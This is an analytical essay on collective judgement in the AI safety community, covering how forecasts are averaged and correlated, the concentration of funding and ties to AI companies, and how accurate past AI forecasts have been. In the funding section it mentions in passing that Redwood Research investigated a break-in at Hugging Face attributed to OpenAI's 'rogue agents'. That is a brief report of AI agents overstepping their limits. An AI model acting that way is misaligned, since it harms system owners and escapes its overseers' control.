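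*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example in which averaging makes the result worse. A professor tells a class that everyone's answer missed in the same direction, and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of the miss. The students would lose more marks, on average, if they all handed in the class average than if they each handed in their own answer. They would still be wise to discuss the problem, so the benefit of discussion must come from something other than averaging. The post also points out that the identity would hold if someone weighed the experts and treated their weights as forecasts of the oil price, so the identity is a fact about numbers and not evidence about how people reason.

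The algebra is still useful for distinguishing improvement in the members' average accuracy from improvement in the group's accuracy. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after people influence one another, and finds that the change in the members' average error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. If the four forecasters compared notes and all moved to 40, their average squared error would fall from 750 to 400, but the group's would stay at 400.

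Krogh and Vedelsby also concluded that disagreement sets a minimum for how wrong people are. The group's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the variance of their estimates, which anyone can calculate before the truth is known. If half of a group expects superintelligence in 2030 and half in 2050, the variance is 100, and they will miss by at least ten years on average, whenever it arrives. If everyone says 2040, the variance is zero, and they may all be right or all be wrong by decades.

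Making a group more varied can also make its members less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that more disagreement improves the group's result if the individual errors do not grow. They created disagreement among neural networks by withholding different training examples from each. This increases the individual errors, but they conjectured that it could increase disagreement by more, so that the group would still gain. To test this, they trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple function, holding back a different 40 from each. The group was about as accurate as when every network had seen all 200. In other versions of the experiment, holding back examples sometimes helped the group and sometimes hurt it.

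### Mistakes that people share

The identity describes a set of forecasts once the truth is known. How much a group can expect to gain in advance depends on error correlation, the degree to which its members' mistakes go in the same direction. Suppose n judges are equally good, with no general tendency to guess too high or too low. Each has an error variance of s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average is the sum of the covariances over all n² pairings of judges, divided by n². The n pairings of a judge with himself contribute s² each, and the other n(n − 1) contribute rs² each, so the average has a variance of

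s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero, and averaging a hundred judges reduces the error variance to a hundredth of one judge's variance, s². If r is 0.5, averaging four judges reduces it to 0.625s², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505s². Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5s², because averaging shrinks only the part of the error peculiar to each judge and leaves the shared part unchanged.

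Judges can make the same mistake without communicating. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled why judges' opinions correlate and found that much depends on how strongly the pieces of information they rely on correlate with one another. For example, two forecasters who read different papers will still tend to make similar errors if the papers draw on the same experiments.

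Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. By their formula, given in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, n judges with correlation r are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent judges. With r = 0.5, a hundred judges are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones. A petition signed by a hundred such judges would deserve about as much weight as the agreement of two people who had reached the same view separately.

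Adding one outsider can therefore reduce error more than adding many insiders. If a fifth judge of the same kind joins the four with r = 0.5, the variance falls from 0.625s² to 0.6s². If the newcomer is just as accurate but makes unrelated errors, it falls to 0.44s², which is lower than a hundred insiders can achieve. Even a less accurate outsider lowers the variance more than a fifth insider would, as long as his error variance is less than five times that of each insider. This assumes that his errors don't lean in one direction.

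*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) analyses this trade-off between accuracy and diversity in general. It shows that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low. But the paper defines a crowd as wise relative to its members, so a wise crowd can still be badly wrong. In its reanalysis of a sports betting experiment where people's predictions were systematically biased, the crowd beat the individuals but was not particularly accurate.

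The same arithmetic shows what factions could contribute. If a hundred judges form two factions of fifty, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each faction and none between them, their average has a variance of 0.255s², about half that of a single faction of a hundred. With ten independent factions of ten, it would be 0.055s². But if the two factions of fifty share a premise that produces a correlation of 0.4 between them, the variance rises to 0.455s². Factions that disagree strongly can therefore still add little to the accuracy of the average, if their errors come from something other than what they disagree about.

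A constant bias is worse still. Page writes the expected squared error of an average as B² + Var/n + (n − 1)Cov/n, where B is the members' average bias, Var their average variance and Cov their average covariance. Adding members shrinks the second term but does not affect B². If a community's members put the danger 10 points too high on average, because worry made them join, then recruiting more people in the same way will not correct the error.

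### Majority votes and common evidence

Some questions, such as whether a moratorium would make a catastrophe less likely, have no number to average and call for a vote. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains it and its modern successors. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, with a probability that approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with three voters, 75 percent with eleven and about 98 percent with 101.

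Majority voting is also a form of averaging. If each correct vote scores 1 and each wrong vote scores 0, the majority is right whenever the average score is above one half. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right and the voters are independent, the average score gets closer to 0.6 as more people vote. If their errors are correlated, the formula for shared errors applies, and adding voters cannot remove all of the variance in the average. The average may then fall below one half, making the majority wrong, even in a very large electorate.

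Secret ballots don't make votes independent in the sense the theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that affect many voters at once, such as the same witnesses, concepts and methods. Suppose the evidence available to everyone is sound three times out of four, and each voter is then right 70 percent of the time. In the remaining cases the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 30 percent of the time. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time overall, and the correlation between voters is just 0.125. But a majority of 101 voters is right only about 75 percent of the time, because it is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Eleven independent voters, each right 60 percent of the time, would do about as well, and a million voters with the same evidence would do no better.

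Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for such common causes, and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Under other assumptions, larger groups can do worse. Kaniovski (2008) found that adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) showed that a suitable voting rule can lead very large groups to the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. A group can meet this condition if it consists of many small circles that think separately, but not if it is one large circle.

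Competence matters as much as independence. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that when voters are independent but differ in ability, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if the voters' average chance of being right is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above one half. For example, if one voter is always right and two others are each right 28 percent of the time, the average is 52 percent, but the majority is right only 48 percent of the time.

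### Pooling 20 percent and 0.12 percent

Most people would average growth rates or dates by taking the mean, but there are at least two defensible ways to average probabilities, and they can give very different results when the forecasts are far apart. After a long structured debate, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in a worried group of forecasters and 0.12 percent in a sceptical group. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 10 percent.

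The alternative is to average the odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Probabilities of 20 percent and 0.12 percent correspond to odds of 0.25 and about 0.0012. The geometric mean of these odds, the square root of their product, is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7 percent. *Aggregating forecasts* notes that the geometric mean of the probabilities gives the same result, once the chances of the event happening and not happening are rescaled to add up to 1.

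The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears a probability of 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another. If one machine pays out 20 percent of the time and another 0.12 percent, and a coin toss decides which you play, you will win about 10 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for the two groups' forecasts if they come from incompatible models of AI and each model is equally likely to be correct.

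The geometric mean is more natural when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. It also gives the same result whether people pool their forecasts before or after they learn something new. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and both update correctly. The geometric mean is then 15 percent whether they pool first or update first. The arithmetic mean is 53 percent if they pool first and 36 percent if they update first.

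Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the worried group had thought the new evidence more likely, so it should get more weight after the evidence arrives. If its weight rises from 50 to 73 percent, as Bayes' rule requires, the second route also leads to 53 percent. The geometric rule keeps the weights equal, so it doesn't account for which group had thought the evidence more likely.

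The geometric rule also fits a common way of scoring forecasts, in which the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* cites a proof that extends the averaging identity to this score. The geometric pool's penalty exactly equals the average member's penalty minus a bonus that depends only on how far apart the forecasts are, not on whether the event happens.

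The two rules also give extreme forecasts very different influence. If the sceptics had said 0.0012 percent, a hundredth of their actual figure, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 10 percent, but the geometric pool would have fallen from 1.7 to about 0.17 percent. Even a forecast of zero from the sceptics would have left the arithmetic mean at 10 percent, whereas under the geometric rule a single forecast of zero brings the pool to zero, whatever the other forecasters say. Choosing a rule for a catastrophe probability therefore means deciding in advance how much influence the most alarmed or the most confident forecaster should have.

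The outcome cannot show which rule was better. The forecast nearest to what happens scores best, so 10 percent will beat 1.7 percent if the catastrophe happens and lose to it otherwise, but 90 percent would do better than both in the first case and zero would in the second. Even if 10 percent is a good forecast, nothing should happen nine times out of ten. A researcher would need many comparable events to compare the rules, of which about ten in a hundred should occur if the first figure is right and fewer than two if the second is. *Aggregating forecasts* mentions empirical support for the geometric rule, but a record on resolved questions is weak guidance for an unprecedented event on which forecasters differ more than a hundredfold.

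Pooling also does not settle whose forecasts to include. Giving the two groups equal weight is itself a judgement about their merits. If there were nine worried forecasters for each sceptic, the arithmetic mean would be 18 percent and the geometric pool 13 percent, even though nobody would have learned anything new about AI. A pooled number can be a sensible basis for a decision when people have to act, but it gives those who disagreed no new reason to agree.

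### When variety improves an average

Variety improves an average most reliably when the errors fall on both sides of the truth. The number of factions in the AI safety community therefore matters less than whether some overestimate what others underestimate. If the factions that accept the danger all misjudge its size in the same direction, people who doubt the danger could correct the average, unless they pull it so far past the truth that it ends up less accurate than before. Nobody can check in advance which will happen. It is easier to examine whether judgements are independent, since one can at least ask whether two people rely on the same experiments or learned their arguments from the same teachers.

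The dissenters also need some competence. A 2008 Econlib review of Page's book on diversity praised him for making individual competence a key condition, unlike summaries that had reduced the book to "diversity is good". A person with unusual opinions and no knowledge adds variance, but it is mostly noise. Krogh and Vedelsby found that a member of a group can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that the best weight to give it is zero. For AI catastrophe, nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to set the weights. Keeping several views is then safer than relying on one. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a weighted average was almost always preferable to the single best member, unless people could identify that member with certainty.

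Finally, averaging helps only if someone combines the views and the decision follows from the result. The factions have no regular procedure for this, and each acts on its own estimates. Suppose five companies are each considering training a dangerous system, and each would go ahead if it put the risk of disaster below 10 percent. If their estimates are 5, 15, 20, 25 and 35 percent, the average is 20 percent and the group would decline. But the company that estimates 5 percent will train the system anyway, because it acts on its own estimate rather than on an average in which the errors would have cancelled.

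## Shared funders, employers and social circles

Averaging the factions' views helps less the more their errors are correlated. Nobody has measured that correlation, but researchers can trace who pays the factions' members, who employs them and whom they trust, and work out which way each tie would push their judgement.

### Who pays for AI safety

Most of the charitable money for AI safety comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for thirteen funders, many of them best guesses from public information:

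| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others together | $32 million | $138 million |

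On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72 percent of the total in 2025 and will supply 54 percent in 2026. The 2026 share may be too low, because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. The table also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so it covers little of what lab safety researchers earn.

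AI safety has fewer independent donors than funding organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, but in 2026 Moskovitz joined him and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, so its staff influence grants made under other names. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, across all its causes.

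In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, recalls strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He argues that a single programme officer's decision can determine whether a group survives. If so, groups in different factions have a reason to make their plans acceptable to the same few people. His evidence is his own recollection, and he acknowledges a business interest in donors spreading their money around. He also concedes that new foundations might add little variety if they hired people who already think alike.

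Coefficient Giving accepts much of this criticism. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) asks other donors to correct the foundation's blind spots. As an example, it says the foundation was slow to act on the view that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, when a smaller fund was already paying for some of that research.

### Ties to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the other investors. Four of the thirteen funders (Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic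 and Schmidt Sciences) are therefore early investors in Anthropic or depend on one.

Coefficient has tried to limit the conflict. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, donate all their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relatives, partners and close friends among the grantees, and Coefficient can take them off a case. Such rules can prevent favouritism, but they can't correct mistaken beliefs held by both staff and grantees.

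Much more money may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated those pledges at $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the valuation had reached $965 billion by June 2026. At that valuation, the pledges would be worth about $97 billion if the founders still hold the same share. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

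Redwood Research, a safety group funded by philanthropy, helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if groups like it come to rely on donated shares in AI companies, a fall in share prices would leave less money for scrutiny. This is a forecast, since Coefficient's money has so far come mostly from Facebook. But a non-profit that expects gifts from Anthropic's staff already has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic.

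Some groups protect their independence from funders better than others. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the publication Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer disclosed that its own main funder is the foundation Coefficient, so even reporting on Coefficient's influence can depend on its grants.

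### What halt advocates receive

Advocates of a halt often complain that donors prefer research that assumes the AI race will continue. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark's essay on the two camps, distinguishes an international agreement to stop the race (Plan 1) from attempts to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues (Plan 2). It claims that Plan 2 gets far more money but gives no figures.

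No funder sorts its grants this way, but published totals allow a rough check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has $64 million for 2026. Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund whose evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, expects to give $45 million in its first round, and the Future of Life Institute listed $7 million in grants for 2025. If all of this money went to halt advocacy, the total would be $116 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a grant of $160 million to a single new alignment research organisation, Resolution. The three funders probably give far less than $116 million to halt advocacy, because they pay for many other things. However, the total leaves out private gifts, other foundations and what the Future of Life Institute spends on its own campaigns.

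Individual groups' finances show a similar gap. PauseAI held a protest in London with 300 participants and ran a campaign across twelve national groups. But it had money only until October 2026, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A reader's comment on *One year of PauseAI UK* quotes the British branch as saying it had no funds beyond the middle of the year. Coefficient committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood and $68 million over three to Epoch.

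Governance funding is harder to measure because nobody publishes a total for the field. Coefficient has funded policy research at Georgetown's center, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Groups that lobby for laws seem to have more trouble raising money than groups that study them. The Center for AI Policy, which worked with the US Congress, appealed to the public for money after its usual donors turned it down. A sympathetic review attributed its collapse to both its own hiring mistakes and donors' preference for research over advocacy.

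The complaint that halt advocacy gets much less funding is therefore very likely right, although nobody knows the ratio. The reason for the gap is much less clear. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a foundation could also turn down protest groups because it doubts that protests work or fears losing its standing in Washington. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* leaves open whether the foundation opposes a halt or was merely uneasy about asking for something so far outside ordinary politics. Whatever the motive, the effect on collective judgement is similar. Many more people can earn a living working on ideas that presuppose a race than on advocating a halt, so a survey of full-time professionals would give those ideas more weight than their merits alone might justify.

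### Salary, equity and access

A lab safety researcher who concludes that nobody should build superintelligence has a lot to lose by resigning. Companies often pay staff partly in equity, which becomes theirs over several years and gains value if the company succeeds. Researchers who resign give up the unvested part, daily contact with colleagues, and access to the newest models, which they may need for their work. Over the years, these incentives can affect what researchers believe even if nobody lies, because people tend to examine unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones.

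A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed ten such biases, including the desire for wealth, the wish to feel important and the fear of looking weird in front of friends. The commenter had also taken people through the argument for a halt step by step and found that some sincerely rejected particular steps. A person can have both a motive and good reasons for a belief, so we can use the list to decide where to look for errors, but it does not show that the researchers are wrong.

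Resignations also make a company's current staff look more united than its current and former staff are as a group. Suppose nine researchers put the chance that their company causes a catastrophe by 2040 at 10 percent, and a tenth researcher puts it at 60 percent. Their average is 15 percent. If the tenth researcher resigns, the average drops to 10 percent, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything.

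Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is an example of such a departure. When he resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as McQue reported, and according to NDTV he left before his equity vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate. We also can't infer much from one resignation about how many colleagues share his view but stay. Some may stay for the money, and others because they think they can do more good inside.

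Like resignation, fear for one's career could keep dissent out of sight. The company employee who told Tegmark he was afraid to sign the 2025 statement is one example. The commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI opposed the statement but encouraged colleagues who supported it to sign. The commenter did not believe they would suffer for it, and reported knowing of no backlash against colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Both anecdotes can be true, because they may be about different companies, and an employee can be afraid even where nobody would punish him. To get round the problem, Tegmark sensibly invited employees to promise to sign if a given number of their colleagues did.

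Pressure can also act on a whole company. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued for measures that help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down".

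Critics see motivated reasoning here, since Anthropic abandoned the promise as it became harder to keep. Its defenders can answer that a company that stops alone gives the lead to rivals who may be less careful. Either explanation would lead to the same rewrite, so the rewrite is weak evidence for either. A better test would be whether Anthropic pauses when it has a clear lead but inadequate safeguards, because it could then no longer justify continuing by pointing to rivals.

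### Motives outside the companies

Halt advocates have the opposite incentive, to keep seeing the danger as large. Their groups depend on donations and volunteers, and people who give up their weekends to protest are usually very worried. A leader who decided the danger was small would disappoint those supporters and might lose the job. Someone who has warned of extinction for twenty years, or has written a book with "everyone dies" in the title, also has a reputation tied to that view and would find it painful to announce that the odds had improved. These pressures can work without large sums of money, so the movement's lack of funds doesn't prove that it is objective.

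The accelerationists' financial interest is more obvious. Their audience also rewards confidence, and an investor known for mocking "doomers" would lose face by becoming one. Like lab researchers with equity, they stand to gain financially if companies keep building AI. If both groups underestimate the danger for that reason, adding accelerationists to an average would make the error worse. Adding halt advocates is more likely to offset it, provided they overestimate the danger by about as much.

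Governance specialists have milder conflicts of interest. They need access to officials, which rewards moderate-sounding proposals, and new laws create jobs for people who write standards and run audits. Their donors' politics also matter. Coefficient acknowledges that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. It probably funds a narrower range of policy ideas than legislators will have to vote on.

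Shared funders, employers and social circles are reasons to expect bias, but no study has measured how biased any faction is. These reasons can also mislead when people apply them selectively, since it is easy to attribute an opponent's views to their salary and one's own to the evidence.

### Teachers, friends and deference

Many lab safety researchers and governance specialists entered the field through the same few programmes. BlueDot Impact had taught more than 4,500 people by October 2025. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, reports that four in five of its former participants take jobs in the field, some at AI companies and some in the US government. Coefficient funds both programmes. People at an AI company and at its regulator may therefore have learned the subject from the same reading list.

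*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) examines how the AI safety community forms its beliefs, looking at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It concludes that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government. This is a plausible account of how beliefs spread, but it doesn't show how strongly the members' errors correlate. Any young field that recruits students and gives prizes would show some of the same pattern.

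Friendship and belief are hard to separate in this community. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that "conformity and belief osmosis" make sincere researchers reluctant to support a halt when they mix with ambitious colleagues. This is one person's impression, and conformity could also shape the beliefs of halt advocates.

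Some deference is deliberate. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), an essay widely read among effective altruists, Gregory Lewis advised people to adopt the view that experts generally hold instead of the one they personally find convincing. Following this advice can make each person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose ten people make equally good and independent estimates, and each then moves halfway towards the estimate of an equally good, independent adviser. Each person's error variance falls by half. But all ten estimates now include the adviser's error, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the error variance of their average rises from 10% to 27.5% of one person's original variance. To avoid this, people can state what they would believe on their own evidence separately from what they believe after deferring.

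Social punishment can also discourage dissent. A co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, wrote on an effective altruism forum that a prominent member of the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor". The co-founder had worked at Epoch, and some critics felt he had used knowledge paid for by safety donors to do the opposite of what those donors wanted. He replied that he had never misused charitable money, that the company had separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work.

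Others in the discussion defended him. One pointed out that he had been arguing against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years, so he hadn't betrayed his own beliefs. Another found his defence unpersuasive but asked readers not to downvote his comment below zero. Several said his accuser was on the fringe of the movement. The episode shows that someone who breaks with the movement's norms can expect public abuse, but not how many people keep quiet as a result.

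The affair may do lasting damage to hiring. One critic of Mechanize argued that it made things harder for donors who want forecasting groups to employ people with different views but don't want to accidentally speed AI up. A cautious donor might now prefer groups whose staff all think alike. But the affair is also evidence against the idea that donors dictate beliefs, because Coefficient had funded Epoch for years and some of Epoch's staff still left to do what most of the safety community opposes.

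### Shared evidence and shared assumptions

People with the same training may agree because the training was right. Doctors from the same few medical schools all believe that smoking causes cancer, and their agreement deserves trust because many separate studies support it. AI safety has fewer separate sources. Its theoretical arguments go back to a small number of writers, and many of its experiments use models from a handful of companies. Many people in several factions also take their figures on the pace of progress from Epoch AI. Epoch's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. Epoch may well be right, but a mistake in its data would mislead opposing factions at the same time, even if everyone was honest.

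Members of the community also criticise one another in public, often harshly. Lewars published his case against relying on one dominant funder on the movement's own forum, and Coefficient has admitted its mistakes in writing. The woman who called the Mechanize founder a traitor had once complained that effective altruists treat criticism as sacred. Such public criticism would not appear in a community that simply enforced agreement. But these disputes are about money, conduct and strategy, and people who share the same view of the technology can argue about all three for years.

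The belief they are most likely to share is that AI will soon transform the world. Coefficient now has a team that plans for this to happen within a few years. Halt advocates cite the same expectation when they call for an immediate ban, as do accelerationists when they promise rapid growth and new cures. The normal technology school is the main group that rejects it. Recent progress has better matched the forecasts of those who expected rapid change, which gives so many people good reason to agree. But if progress slowed sharply, all four factions would have made the same mistake, and averaging their views would not have corrected it.

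## How accurate the camps' forecasts have been

Events since 2022 partly test the factions' shared expectation of rapid AI progress. Most of the scored forecasts come from panels of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). Some researchers worried about AI risk have also published predictions with specific dates and graded them later. Nobody has sorted forecasters by faction, so these groups only roughly represent the camps.

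### The tournament of 2022

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put 172 questions to 169 people over four months in 2022. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines from a few years ahead to 2100. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. An earlier post, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but the later count is more likely to be right.

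*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were the more pessimistic group, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

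By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
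| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results are not independent. One surge in the abilities of language models produced all of them, so a forecaster who missed the surge would have missed every one. Each result alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is closer to the strength of the combined evidence than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent.

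The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology because they expected more change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts also expected more change in AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

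The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so skill or knowledge made some difference to accuracy.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, enough to move a middling forecaster ahead of roughly five in six of the others. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed no change. Individual forecasters were less accurate than both rules. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so these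 rules may be less reliable for AI, where sudden jumps are more common.

Experts and superforecasters both gave each of the four AI results less than an even chance, so the typical member of either group expected slower progress than occurred. Both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology. They made these mistakes even though they differ in training and in how they approach a question, and disagreed widely about the long-run danger. Averaging their forecasts would not have corrected either mistake, because both groups erred in the same direction.

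### A standing panel of experts

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It asks the experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts roughly every month. The early results suggest that the experts still underestimate how fast AI will progress.

In the survey of November and December 2025, experts forecast how well the best AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected it to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied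 that the set held only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five where earlier models had together solved three, so the new model added just two. That makes the miss less dramatic, but the median expert had still expected the score to take five years.

Another miss came in the spring of 2026, on a measure called the time horizon. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 percent success. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*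 (2026). The model had passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two more than seven months before the end of the year.

Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. In two surveys nine months apart, panel members predicted how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. On one question the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

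Superforecasters and experts both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. If it does arrive, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of them will agree that such a system exists, so they are partly predicting other people's opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics found an error in how it had framed an earlier question of this kind.

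### *AI 2027* and other worried forecasters

The best-known forecast by worried researchers, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story in dated instalments about how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the companies race on and another in which they slow down. It includes many numbers so that readers can check it later.

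In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

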